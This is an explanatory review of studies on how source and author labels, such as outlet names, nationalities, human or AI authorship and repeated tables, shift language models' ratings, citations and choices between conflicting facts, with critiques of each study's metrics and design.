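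Counts can suggest the opposite bias from a controlled test. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) asked three models with web search for the latest news on 24 topics and compared the outlets with those on Google News. GPT-4o-mini gave more prominence to right-leaning outlets than Google News did. But when Dai and colleagues gave the same model one article from each side, it cited the left-leaning one more often. Both results can be correct because they have different baselines and only the first includes the search.

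To isolate the model's own choice, an experimenter has to keep the search results fixed. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, did this for questions about the 2026 American midterm elections and changed only what six models had stored in memory about the user. A note that the user preferred a certain publisher made the models 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to include it among their first three citations. The outlets kept their own names, so this was not a label swap, but Song and colleagues applied the same method to labels when they hid and then restored the web addresses in real search results.

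### Do models favour the more reliable outlets?

The results from Dai and colleagues and from Khan and colleagues can't show whether the left-leaning names deserved extra weight. They might deserve some. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023, revised 2025) note that the left-leaning outlets in their larger list tend to have higher ratings from human experts.

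They gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta only the web domains of 7,523 news sources and asked for a credibility rating between 0 and 1 for each. Like Khan and colleagues' direct test, this measures stated preferences, but a model can also reply that it doesn't know the source. Larger models gave that reply more often, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's.

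Yang and Menczer compared the rankings of the 3,077 sources that every model rated, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.79 between pairs of models but only 0.50 between models and experts. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that they are right about an outlet, since they share opinions that the experts don't. Yang and Menczer suggest that models from different companies learned from much of the same text, though they did not test this.

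To measure political skew, Yang and Menczer subtracted the expert rating from the model's rating for each of 2,683 sources, so that a left-leaning outlet would not count as favoured merely because experts also rated it highly. By this measure, seven of the nine models (all but GPT-4 and o1-mini) were more generous to left-leaning sources than to right-leaning ones. The expert ratings therefore don't explain all of the preference for left-leaning outlets, at least when models rate outlets by domain alone. But the expert ratings may themselves be skewed, which would directly affect the result.

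The skew also depends on the role the prompt gives the model. When the prompt said that the model identified as a Republican, all nine models favoured right-leaning sources. When it said "Independent", five had no significant skew and four still leaned left. All nine agreed with the experts more closely in that role than with no assigned role. Hagar found that citations also shifted to the right when the model's memory described the user as a Republican.

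### Guessing an article's politics

In *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, Park and Kim (2025) asked models to classify news articles as left, centre or right. Each model classified each article once with no outlet named and once under each of nine outlet names. The left-leaning names were the Associated Press, *The Guardian* and *HuffPost*, the centre names were BBC News, *Forbes* and CNBC, and the right-leaning names were Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and Breitbart. The main dataset has 4,500 articles.

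Their metric, the source-induced prediction shift (SIPS), combines the size of the changes with their direction. Left counts as −1, centre as 0 and right as +1. The shift d is the model's answer with a name minus its answer without one. For each article,

AS = (average |d| for left names + average |d| for centre names + average |d| for right names) / 6.

AS stands for absolute sensitivity, and dividing by 6 keeps it between 0 and 1. The other part, agreement coherence (AC), is the share of the three groups of names that behave as expected. Left names should move the answer to the left on average, right names should move it to the right, and centre names should move it by no more than 0.3. After averaging both parts over all articles,

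SIPS = √((AS² + AC²) / 2).

Suppose a model rates an article centre when no name is given, left under every left name, centre under every centre name and right under every right name. Then AS = (1 + 0 + 1)/6 ≈ 0.33, AC = 1 and SIPS ≈ 0.75. A model that ignores names has an AS of 0, but its ratings under centre names still count as expected, so its AC is 1/3 and its SIPS is 0.24.

The combined score can hide large differences. A model that rates an article "left" when no name is shown and "right" under all nine names also scores 0.75, with an AS of 1 and an AC of 1/3. Park and Kim recommend reporting all three figures. The table gives them for the main dataset, before and after Park and Kim rewrote the prompt.

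| Model | AS before | AS after | AC before | AC after | SIPS before | SIPS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Phi-4 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

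Before the rewriting, all six models gave different answers depending on the outlet's name, mostly in the direction of the outlet's politics. Instruction-tuned models scored higher than their base models.

In this task, an outlet's politics is good evidence of an article's slant, since most Breitbart articles, for example, lean right. Names had the most influence on articles without a strong slant, as expected if the models treat them as evidence. However, Park and Kim told the models to judge the text by its language, tone and framing, which don't include the outlet's name. The shifts are therefore better evidence that the models failed to follow the instruction than that they misjudged the outlets.

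Names of outlets that don't exist also shifted some models' answers. Park and Kim made up names by combining parts of real ones, such as *Intercept Times* and *BreitWire*, and had GPT-4.1 invent others, such as *Equity Times* and *Patriot's Chronicle*. The combined right-leaning names moved Qwen's answers 0.45 to the right on average, and the combined left-leaning names moved them 0.28 to the left. These outlets have no record, so the shifts must have come from the words in their names. The effect was uneven, though, and the right-leaning names that GPT-4.1 invented hardly moved Phi-4's answers.

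### What rewriting the prompt achieved

Park and Kim then had GPT-4.1 improve the classification prompt. In each round, it received the earlier prompts with their scores on ten centre articles and wrote a new one. This continued until SIPS fell below 0.3 or GPT-4.1 had made ten attempts. The prompt for Qwen took seven rounds and grew from 550 to 2,969 characters. Its instructions were to disregard all outside knowledge, mark every loaded word, score each by strength and position, and add up the scores for each side.

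Sensitivity to names fell by roughly two thirds for Gemma, Mistral and GPT-4.1. Park and Kim conclude that Qwen, which had the largest drop in SIPS, also "became insensitive to media outlet names", but its sensitivity fell only from 0.44 to 0.39. Nearly all of its drop in SIPS came from AC, which fell to 0.09, below the 0.33 of a model that ignores names. At that AC, even the centre outlets' names moved Qwen's answer by more than 0.3 on at least 73% of the articles. Names still changed its answers, but no longer in the expected direction. Sensitivity had fallen to 0.10 on the ten articles used to write the prompt, so the improvement did not carry over to the full dataset.

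A low score might also come with reduced accuracy. Qwen's final prompt includes an instruction to answer "centre" unless one side clearly dominates, and the ten articles used to test each version were all from the centre. A model that called every article centre would get the best possible sensitivity score but be useless as a classifier. Park and Kim do not report how often the models classified articles correctly with the new prompts.

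### Summaries of the same article

For summaries, the models received an article with an outlet's name and a plain request to summarise it in three, five or ten sentences. Park and Kim quote short phrases from Gemma's summaries of a speech by Barack Obama. Gemma wrote that Obama "cast Trump as a threat" under *HuffPost*'s name and "painted Trump as a threat" under the BBC's. Under Breitbart's name, it left the remark out. The omission matters more than the change of verb, because a reader of that summary would not learn that Obama had made the criticism.

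The evidence for a systematic effect is much weaker than this example suggests. Park and Kim used software to find the people and organisations in each summary and classify their portrayal as positive, negative or neutral. In Mistral's five-sentence summaries, adding an outlet's name changed the share of negative portrayals by an average of 16 percentage points. But the models' word choice was partly random, so two summaries from the same prompt would also differ, and Park and Kim do not report by how much. The change was also almost identical for the names of left, centre and right outlets, at 15.9, 15.9 and 15.8 points. These averages ignore the direction of the change, so they can't show whether the summaries moved towards the outlet's politics.

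A second program rated the summaries' politics from 0 for left to 2 for right. Only Gemma's averages rose in the expected order, from 0.69 under left names to 0.72 under centre names and 0.76 under right names. Qwen's summaries averaged 0.87 under left names and 0.72 under centre names, so the left names seem, if anything, to have moved them right. Five people also judged the three versions of the summaries for ten articles, and in 34 of 50 cases they saw a different political stance in at least one version. They did not compare summaries written under the same name, so some of those differences may be ordinary variation in wording.

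A model may also flag a false label. Park and Kim put a false Breitbart label on an article about Donald Trump's press conference on the violence in Charlottesville. Llama-3.3-70B summarised the article, then added an unrequested note that it was not from Breitbart and seemed to come from a liberal or left-leaning source.

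## The same text credited to different authors

Author labels such as "a person from China" and "AI-generated" change how models rate a text, even though each covers an enormous range of texts, good and bad. Many author labels are much vaguer than a news outlet's name, which can be good evidence about an article because the outlet has a record. An academic title or a well-known university at least suggests expertise.

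### Statements credited to people from different countries

In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner (the January 2025 release of R1), xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large. The models first wrote 4,800 statements, 50 per model on each of 24 topics, including vaccination mandates, renewable energy and the war in Gaza. The prompt asked for one paragraph giving what the model thought was "the right position to hold".

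Each of the four models then rated all 4,800 statements under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. In the blind condition, the prompt named no author. In the others, it credited the statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models, identified by name and country.

The rating ran from 0 (complete disagreement with the statement) to 1 (complete agreement) and was followed by a short explanation. Germani and Spitale averaged the ratings, reported the averages as percentages, and measured each label's effect against the blind condition.

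In the blind condition, the average was above 90% for every pairing of a rating model with a writing model, and mostly around 95%. In the University of Zurich's press release on the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, Spitale concludes that "there is no LLM war of ideologies". The average is weaker evidence for this than it sounds. It measures how strongly models endorsed paragraphs that they or other models had written, not the share of statements on which two models reached the same verdict. Those paragraphs were mostly moderate, so a model that approved of any moderate paragraph would score highly. Statements written to defend opposing positions would have been a harder test.

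The averages also hide some disagreement. On Taiwan's sovereignty, DeepSeek's blind ratings averaged 92% for its own statements and 56% for Grok 2's.

All four models gave lower ratings on average when the prompt credited the statements to "a person from China". DeepSeek's fell the most, by 6.2 points across all topics. On the three topics in politics and international relations (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), Germani and Spitale report falls of 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's fall was not statistically significant, although it was larger than o3-mini's, possibly because the test compares the ratings' ranks, and a few very low ratings can lower an average without changing the ranks much.

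The 24 topics form eight groups of equal size, so the politics group's average fall of 24.4 points contributes 24.4 / 8 ≈ 3.1 points, or half, of DeepSeek's overall fall. Within that group, DeepSeek's ratings fell by 23.2 points on Ukraine but rose by 1.2 on Gaza. If the three topics count equally, the fall on Taiwan must have been about 51 points, since (51.3 + 23.2 − 1.2) / 3 ≈ 24.4.

The Chinese label had no visible effect on ratings of statements about the environment. It lowered DeepSeek's ratings of statements on media freedom but had no significant effect for those on health misinformation or social media regulation. The label "a person from the US", rather than the Chinese one, lowered ratings of statements on healthcare, especially when Grok 2 was the judge.

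### What a lower rating could mean

Some ratings collapsed completely. The table gives four of Germani and Spitale's examples, in which the same model rated the same statement twice.

| Statement | Model | "A person" | With nationality | Model's reason for the lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan is a sovereign state | DeepSeek | 85% | 0% (China) | A Chinese person should support the One-China principle |
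| Media should be independent | DeepSeek | 95% | 20% (China) | It conflicts with China's state-controlled media |
| Russia's war on Ukraine is wrong | DeepSeek | 95% | 15% (China) | China is officially neutral |
| Healthcare should be universal and publicly funded | Grok 2 | 95% | 0% (US) | It doesn't match the American system |

Germani and Spitale argue that these falls occur because the models predict that people share their government's position, and then evaluate the statement from that point of view. They do not attribute the falls to xenophobia.

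A model might read the author's nationality as context that changes the question, which differs from discounting an argument because a Chinese person made it. It might report whether the statement fits its supposed author instead of whether it agrees. Or it might take a general statement about healthcare to be about the author's own country, where it would be false. The prompt allows these readings because it mentions the author without explaining why or telling the model to disregard the information.

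The pattern across topics fits this reading better than it fits a general distrust of Chinese authors, which should have lowered ratings on Gaza and the environment too. Such distrust also couldn't explain why the American label lowered ratings of statements about healthcare. But it may still play a part, because DeepSeek's ratings outside politics and international relations fell by an average of about 3.6 points under the Chinese label, and it is not clear that all of those statements clashed with an official position.

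The models' explanations are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence of what caused the ratings, because the prompt asked for the rating first and a model could have generated a justification to fit it. DeepSeek's reasoning is slightly better evidence because the model writes it before answering. DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 0% when the prompt credited it to DeepSeek itself, "a LLM from China", but rated a very similar statement 50% in the blind condition. Germani and Spitale found that its reasoning went back and forth between judging the argument and keeping to the Chinese government's view.

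The design can't show whether the models judged the text itself differently or judged how well the opinion fit the author. An experimenter could test this by adding statements that defend the Chinese government's position. Models that distrust Chinese authors would also rate these statements lower when they are credited to one, whereas models checking whether the opinion fits the author would rate them the same or higher. The experimenter could also ask separately whether the model agrees with a statement and whether the named author is likely to hold that view.

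On either reading, the label gets too much weight if the user wants to know whether the model agrees, because an author's nationality is not evidence about whether Taiwan should be independent. Using such ratings in a moderation tool would mainly harm people who disagree with their own government. A Chinese critic of Beijing, for example, would score lower than a French writer for the same text.

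### Human and AI labels on health advice

Germani and Spitale also found that most models rated statements slightly lower when the prompt credited them to a language model. In the press release, Spitale says this "suggests a built-in distrust of machine-generated content". That is a strong conclusion to draw from very small drops of 0.9 points for Mistral, 0.5 for DeepSeek and 0.3 for Grok 2. Crediting the statements to "a person" also lowered these models' ratings slightly, and o3-mini's ratings rose by about 0.6 points under both labels.

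Human readers seem to have a similar bias. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) found that people had little preference between unlabelled human and AI texts, but were biased against texts labelled as AI-generated when the experimenters swapped the labels.

In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared people and models on the same task. They took 150 health questions, each with an answer by a human professional, and had GPT-4o write a second answer of similar length and format. Each answer could appear under a human or an AI label, regardless of its actual source. Forty people, most of them under 35, each read 12 answers and rated them on a five-point scale for qualities such as credibility and reliability. Nobody saw the same answer under both labels. The table gives their average trust scores.

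| Who wrote the answer | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

Overall, the human label raised trust by 0.13 points, from 3.67 to 3.80. The true author made a larger difference in the averages, with 3.85 for GPT-4o's answers and 3.62 for the professionals', although Sun and colleagues describe this effect as smaller. Participants trusted GPT-4o's answers labeled as AI more than the professionals' answers labeled as human.

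The human label participants saw was "Human Professionals", which suggests medical expertise as well as a human author, so some of the 0.13 points may come from trust in professionals. An "anonymous internet user" label might have had the opposite effect.

Sun and colleagues then gave the task to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. All eight rated the same answers as more trustworthy when they carried the human label, and most of the differences were statistically significant. The models also preferred GPT-4o's answers, as the participants had.

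This seems to conflict with the finding by Nahar and colleagues that human and AI labels hardly changed models' ratings of a comment's logic. Both studies tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the difference. What the models were asked to judge may explain it better. A model can check a comment's logic by reading it, but it often can't tell from a paragraph whether health advice is reliable, so it has more reason to consider the author.

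The trust score averages 13 items, ranging from "I trust this information" to "I can read the information easily". The author could reasonably affect the rating for the first but has no bearing on the second. Comparing the items separately would show whether the models used the label only as evidence of reliability or let it affect every rating.

In a follow-up test with six open models, Sun and colleagues also included a baseline that replaced the author label with a meaningless tag in the same place and format. Ratings under this tag were closer to those under the human label than to those under the AI label, so the effect in models seems to be mainly a penalty for AI authorship rather than a bonus for human authorship. The study measured how much people and models trusted the answers, not how accurate the answers were, so it doesn't establish whether AI-written advice deserves a penalty.

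### Where people and models looked

Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the label more often when it named human professionals, and at the answer more often when the label named AI. Sun and colleagues interpret this as people scrutinizing the answer more closely when the label makes it seem less credible. If so, the AI label made people read somewhat more carefully, which is what disclosing AI authorship is supposed to do.

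For the models, the nearest equivalent is *attention*. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes to the calculation at each step. Sun and colleagues took the weights in the model's last layer at the moment it gave its rating. Because the answer is much longer than the label, they divided each region's total weight by its number of tokens and compared the two:

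LogRatio = log (attention per label token / attention per answer token).

Suppose the label has 10 tokens with a total weight of 0.05, and the answer has 200 tokens with a total weight of 0.40. The label gets 0.005 per token and the answer 0.002, so the ratio is 2.5 and its natural logarithm is about 0.92. A positive number means that each label token got more attention on average than each answer token. The label can still get less attention in total, and in this example the answer got eight times as much.

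The LogRatio was positive in all six models, and higher under the human label than under the AI label. Trust was also higher under the human label, but this doesn't show that attention to the label produced the trust. The meaningless tag often drew more attention than either real label, so if attention measured influence on the rating, that tag would often have had the most influence.

These weights are also an imperfect measure of influence in general, because a token can have a large weight and still have little effect on the rating. Earlier layers may also have already moved information from the label into the answer's tokens, so the last layer's weight on the label's tokens can leave out much of the label's influence.

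The label swap shows that the label affected the rating, but the attention weights alone can't show how. An experimenter could block the model's attention to the label while leaving the label in the prompt. If the difference in ratings then disappeared, attention to the label would be part of the cause. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements are only correlates, and suggest removing the label's tokens or moving the label as next steps.

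They also measured uncertainty, using the probability p that the model assigned to each of the five possible ratings:

entropy = −Σ p log p.

A model that is certain to answer "4" has an entropy of 0, while one split evenly between "3" and "4" has an entropy of about 0.69. Entropy was higher under the AI label, and roughly the same under the human label and the meaningless tag. Sun and colleagues conclude that the AI label made the models less certain. However, a label that moves a model from a certain "4" to an even split between "3" and "4" raises the entropy and also lowers the average rating. The higher entropy may therefore reflect the same fall in trust rather than a separate effect.

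### Citations and delegated decisions

An author label can also affect which texts a model cites. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) gave three models a question and a list of search results, only one of which contained the answer. The prompt told the models to cite only relevant documents. In one version, people had written all the documents, but the experimenters labelled the relevant one "human" and the rest "LLM", or the reverse.

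GPT-4 cited the relevant document for 74.0% of the questions in one benchmark when that document was labelled as human-written, and for 70.6% when the labels were reversed. The gap was larger for Mistral-7B (5.4 points) and Llama-3-8B (8.0 points). All three models also favoured the human label when a language model had rewritten every document, so they were responding to the label rather than the writing style.

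These results are better evidence of a mistake than the trust ratings are. Whether a document contains the answer doesn't depend on who wrote it, so the label should have had no effect. The label mostly affected which documents the models credited. The share of correct answers changed by at most 2.4 percentage points, and GPT-4 did slightly better when the relevant document had the "LLM" label.

The preference for humans can reverse when a model has to choose which source to rely on. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms across a range of tasks. But when the models saw how both had performed and had to rely on one for a prediction, they tended to choose the algorithm, even when the human experts had done better. Smaller models were more prone to this gap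 between stated and revealed preferences.

### Text from the user and text from a database

In *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of label, which is whether the user supplied a passage or the system retrieved it from a database. Despite the title, they did not compare human-written with AI-written text.

Li and colleagues started from questions about Wikipedia articles. For each question, they made two passages with much the same content, except that one gave the right answer and the other a wrong one. They presented one passage to the model as the user's and the other as the database's. They then recorded how often the model answered wrongly when the passage with the wrong answer was credited to the user, and how often when it was credited to the database. The table gives the difference between these error rates in percentage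 points, for both orders of the passages.

| Model | Database's passage first | User's passage first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Gemma | 14.1 | 12.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 16.2 | 12.1 | 14.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 8.9 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Mistral | 17.3 | 11.4 | 14.4 |
| Vicuna | 23.1 | 1.5 | 12.3 |

Every model made more errors when the wrong passage came from the user. For Vicuna, nearly all of the difference disappears when the user's passage comes first, so the order of the passages clearly matters for that model, although Li and colleagues conclude that it is not a significant factor. These are old models, but the newer Llama-3-8B showed a similar gap, with error rates of 21.5% when the user's passage was wrong and 6.1% when the database's passage was wrong.

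Li and colleagues call this authority bias and attribute it to undue trust in the user's authority as a human. But a model that relied on the user's paragraphs may simply have been following instructions. The user's part of the prompt begins "Please read the following paragraphs and answer my questions", which sounds like a request to answer from those paragraphs. The experimenters could have tested for trust in humans by keeping that request fixed and changing only the stated origin of the passage.

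The models' memory may also have reduced the effect. Li and colleagues asked five of the models which passage was more credible and told them which one was the user's. The models chose correctly only 49% to 59% of the time. Yet they answered most of the questions correctly even when the user's passage was wrong, perhaps because they had learned the facts from Wikipedia. Using questions about invented people and places would prevent them from relying on memory.

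## Conflicting facts from invented sources

Schuster and colleagues invented the facts in their experiment so that the models could not answer from memory. They also invented the sources. A model that trusts *The New York Times* over a stranger on social media may be responding to that paper's reputation in the training data or to newspapers in general. An invented newspaper has no such reputation, so the model can only respond to the type of source it seems to be.

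The facts come from NeoQA, an existing dataset of fictional people, organisations, buildings, events and other things, each described by a table of attributes. For 373 of them, the experimenters made copies of the table with one value changed. They shifted dates and amounts within a limited range, and drew other values from lists or had a language model propose them. One experimenter checked every alternative by hand. This produced 7,440 pairs of tables that contradict each other on a single point. In one pair, a small business owner named Sarah Kim was born on 15 October 1986 in one table and on 14 August 1987 in the other. When no sources were named, the 13 models chose the altered values between 49% and 54% of the time, so neither version was noticeably more plausible.

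Each table could have one of four types of source. Government agencies had names like "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights". Newspaper names, such as "Arvenholm Examiner", combined a fictional place with a naming pattern common among American papers. Social media users had handles such as @GrantedMortal7505, and ordinary people had common American names such as Matthew Chen. When asked to identify a source's type, every model gave the intended one at least 98% of the time.

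The models are all instruction-tuned and have openly available weights. They come from four families (Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3) and have between 3 and 72 billion parameters.

### The probability shift

The model reads the two tables, a question such as "What is the date of birth of Sarah Kim?" and two possible answers, A and B. It has to reply with one letter. Instead of counting replies, Schuster and colleagues read off the probability that the model gives to each letter and rescale the two so that they add up to 1. The source preference for a pair of tables is then

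SP = P(A with source labels) − P(A without source labels).

In an invented example, answer A is 1986 and the competing answer is 1987. Without source labels, the model gives 1986 a probability of 60% when the 1986 table comes first and 40% when it comes second. Crediting the 1986 table to the civil registry and the 1987 table to a social media user raises these probabilities to 75% and 51%, increases of 15 and 11 points that average 13. The model's position bias doesn't distort the result, because each order of the tables is compared with its own baseline.

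Measuring probabilities also keeps a label that barely tips a forced choice from counting as a complete reversal.

A shift of 13 points means that the models gave more weight to the registry's name, attached to 1986, than to the user's handle, attached to 1987. This could be because the registry gained trust or because the user lost it. To find out, the experimenters compared each type of source with a table marked "No source available". All 13 models preferred the table with a source, even if the source was a random handle. But the "No source available" label may itself make a table look suspect. In another version, the experimenters dropped the label and removed all mention of sources from the instructions. Almost all the models still favoured tables from institutions, though less strongly, while naming an individual had mixed effects. Much of the handle's advantage may therefore have come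 from the contrast with a table explicitly marked as unsourced.

### Institutions before individuals

When both tables had a source, the models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to ordinary people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. No model had circular preferences, such as preferring government to newspapers, newspapers to people, and people to government.

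Schuster and colleagues measured agreement between the models using Kendall's W, which can compare any number of rankings at once. W is calculated from the sum of the ranks that each type of source received. If all 13 models had agreed, the sums would have been 13, 26, 39 and 52, and W would have been 1. If their rankings had cancelled out completely, each sum would have been 32.5 and W would have been 0. W was 0.74. It stayed between 0.71 and 0.83, and the overall order remained the same, when the experimenters changed the answer letters to numbers, reworded the instructions or drew less attention to the sources.

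The government's lead may be partly due to how the experimenters chose the agencies. They matched the agency to the subject, so a civil registry supplied the facts about people. Registries record births, so people would reasonably trust one over a stranger about a birthday. A model that did the same might be responding to the agency's expertise, much as some models preferred a medical journal only for medical papers. Attributing the birthday to an unrelated agency, such as a transport department, would show how much of the preference is for government sources in general.

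The experiment cannot show authority bias because its sources are invented. The Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, for example, has no record of accuracy with which to compare the models' trust. Schuster and colleagues describe the order without endorsing it. They think trust in institutions is generally good, but point out that lobbyists can capture institutions and that a marginalised person's account may be more credible than the official one.

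The order is also a weak guide to how models treat any particular outlet. Models that chose between real news outlets treated them very differently, although all those outlets would count as newspapers or broadcasters here. A well-known individual can outrank a newspaper, as Oppenheimer outranked *Pravda* for the Yale students. All the prompts were in English, and the newspaper and personal names followed American patterns. The order might change in a country where people trust the state press less, or in a language where the models' training text expresses different opinions of it.

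### Circulation, followers and personal details

The models tended to favour sources with larger audiences. This held when one invented newspaper had a circulation of at most 5,000 and its rival at least 25,000, and when one social media user had fewer than 100 followers and the other at least 1,000. To check whether large numbers alone caused the preference, the experimenters relabelled the circulation figure as an "Article ID". The preference disappeared, so it had depended on what the number meant.

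Circulation is weak evidence of accuracy, since some tabloids are popular, and follower counts are even weaker because people can buy followers. But the models had no other way to tell the two sources apart, so a slight preference for the larger one would be reasonable. We can't say how strong that preference should be, because the papers are invented.

Personal details mattered much less. Most models slightly preferred people with an academic title, women, older people, and newspapers from the same place as the subject. Schuster and colleagues were surprised that these effects were so weak, because some of the same details affect how credible people find a speaker. The preference for women was also unexpected, since the studies they cite found that human readers consider men more credible. However, a professor has no special knowledge of Sarah Kim's birthday, so a careful reader would also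 give the title little weight. Titles might matter more if the question called for expertise.

### Asking which source is more credible

To measure stated preferences, the experimenters removed the tables and asked the models which of two sources was more credible, using 20 wordings. They compared the answers with the models' choices for 15 contrasts, such as government against newspaper or old against young, which made 195 comparisons across 13 models. The direct question produced a significantly stronger preference in the same direction in 139 comparisons and reversed a significant preference in 38, or about one in five.

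The reversals tended to occur where a model's choices had differed from the other models'. For example, only Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured younger people over older ones when choosing between tables, but both favoured older people when asked directly. Across all the contrasts, the models agreed more in their direct answers (W = 0.77) than in their choices (W = 0.59). The direct answers therefore seem to reflect a shared, conventional view of who is credible, which the choices follow less closely. Auditing a model only by asking it about sources would identify the direction of most preferences correctly, but would overestimate their strength and miss the unusual ones.

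A model can also identify the more reliable source without using that information to choose between conflicting claims. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models short invented scenarios in which two observers contradict each other. One observer's past reports had been right 7 times out of 8 and the other's 4 times out of 8. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B all identified the better observer at least 99% of the time. But swapping the two records shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 percentage points, GPT-5.4's by 6.3 and Qwen3.8-27B's by 0.

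Unlike the names in Schuster and colleagues' tables, these records give a standard for judging the models' choices. When nothing else separates the observers, a model should side with the one who has been right more often. GPT-6 Sol's complete reversal is therefore correct, while Qwen's indifference means the label had too little influence on it.

### Showing the same table twice

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether quantity could outweigh authority. They set one data table from a government agency against the conflicting version from social media, and strengthened the social media side in three ways. The table below gives the average change in source preference, in percentage points, compared with one data table on each side.

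| Social media side | Accounts named | Copies of the table | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| Two accounts named above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |

With two accounts and two tables, all 13 models switched to the social media version. This could be sensible. If the agency is right 90% of the time, the sources are independent and only two answers are possible, then two users who both contradict the agency are more likely to be right than it is when each user is right more than 75% of the time.

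But the other two rows show that the models hardly considered how many accounts agreed. Naming both accounts above a single table conveys the same agreement, yet the models still preferred government. When one account's table was shown twice, which adds no evidence, every model except Llama-3.1-70B switched to the repeated version. On average, a second copy of the table made a difference of about 28 points when two accounts were named (33.9 − 6.2), while a second account made a difference of only about 4 points when there were two copies (33.9 − 30.0).

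Repetition also helped tables with no source, and those that appeared twice usually beat sourced ones. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither version had a source, so the source labels still had some influence.

Repetition could overturn the preference for government, but that preference may have been weak. In an early version of the paper, Gemma-3-4B favoured government over social media by only 3.4 points in the pairs used to test the later fine-tuning. A shift of around 30 points would reverse a preference several times that size.

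Schuster and colleagues compare the models' preference for repeated tables to the *illusory truth effect*, in which people find a claim truer if they have seen it before. But choosing a repeated table doesn't show that a model would rate the claim as truer. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tested models as users of a simulated social network. Repetition raised Gemma-3-4B's ratings of content more for truth than for any other quality, as the illusory truth effect predicts, but it raised Qwen2.5-7B's ratings equally for every quality. The two models may therefore have preferred the repeated tables for different reasons.

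### From repeated tables to repeated prose

Schuster and colleagues used tables to keep writing style from affecting the choice, so the two copies were identical word for word. In search results, a repeated claim is usually reworded. Naphade (2026) tested this kind of repetition, without source labels, in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*. The experiment gave a model up to ten passages that opposed its initial answer to a disputed yes-or-no question, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. The passages were either different web documents or paraphrases of a single one.

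Paraphrases changed the answer more often than different documents did, in 75.6% of cases versus 63.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 69.8% versus 62.9% for Llama-3.1-70B. So repetition can also work in ordinary prose. With only one or two passages, however, different documents were more effective for Llama, and paraphrases became more effective only with more passages. Repetition also had less effect when the model had first read a passage from each side. Different documents then affected Llama more than paraphrases did, though this was not consistent in smaller models. Llama-3.1-70B was also the model that resisted the repeated tables, which likewise showed both sides.

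Newer models may be less easily swayed by repetition. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, repeating a report moved GPT-5.4's choices by 2.7 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 17.3. GPT-6 Sol's choices moved 23.0 points in the opposite direction, as if the repetition had made the report less convincing. The models responded more to independent evidence. When two messengers passed on two separate observations instead of the same one, the shift was 75.0 points for GPT-5.4, 27.0 for Claude and 42.3 for GPT-6 Sol.

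The models in the table experiment mostly failed to make this distinction. The newer models may explain the difference in results, but the task changed too. The scenarios describe where each report came from and have no labels such as "government" or "social media", so they don't test whether repeating a claim can still make a model prefer it to one from an official source.

### An instruction and a round of training

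Schuster and colleagues told the models to identify which sources supported each answer and "assess the credibility of those sources before deciding". This strengthened the original preferences and weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases not enough to restore the order the models had shown without repetition. Also telling them that simple repetition should not influence the choice worked slightly better. Only the largest Llama model returned to its original order.

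The prompt may have made this instruction hard to follow. It asked the models to assess each source but also to reply with a single letter, which left no room to write the assessment down. The experimenters measured the probability of that letter. A model that can reason at length before it answers might do better, but the experiment did not test this.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with a more explicit prompt. Without it, exchanging the observers' records moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 1.0 point. The effect rose to 25.6 points when the prompt restated the relevant facts after the scenario, and to 64.4 points when it organised them by source and added a rule for weighing evidence. The same additions barely changed how the smaller Qwen3.5-9B used the records, so a prompt that works for one model may not work for another.

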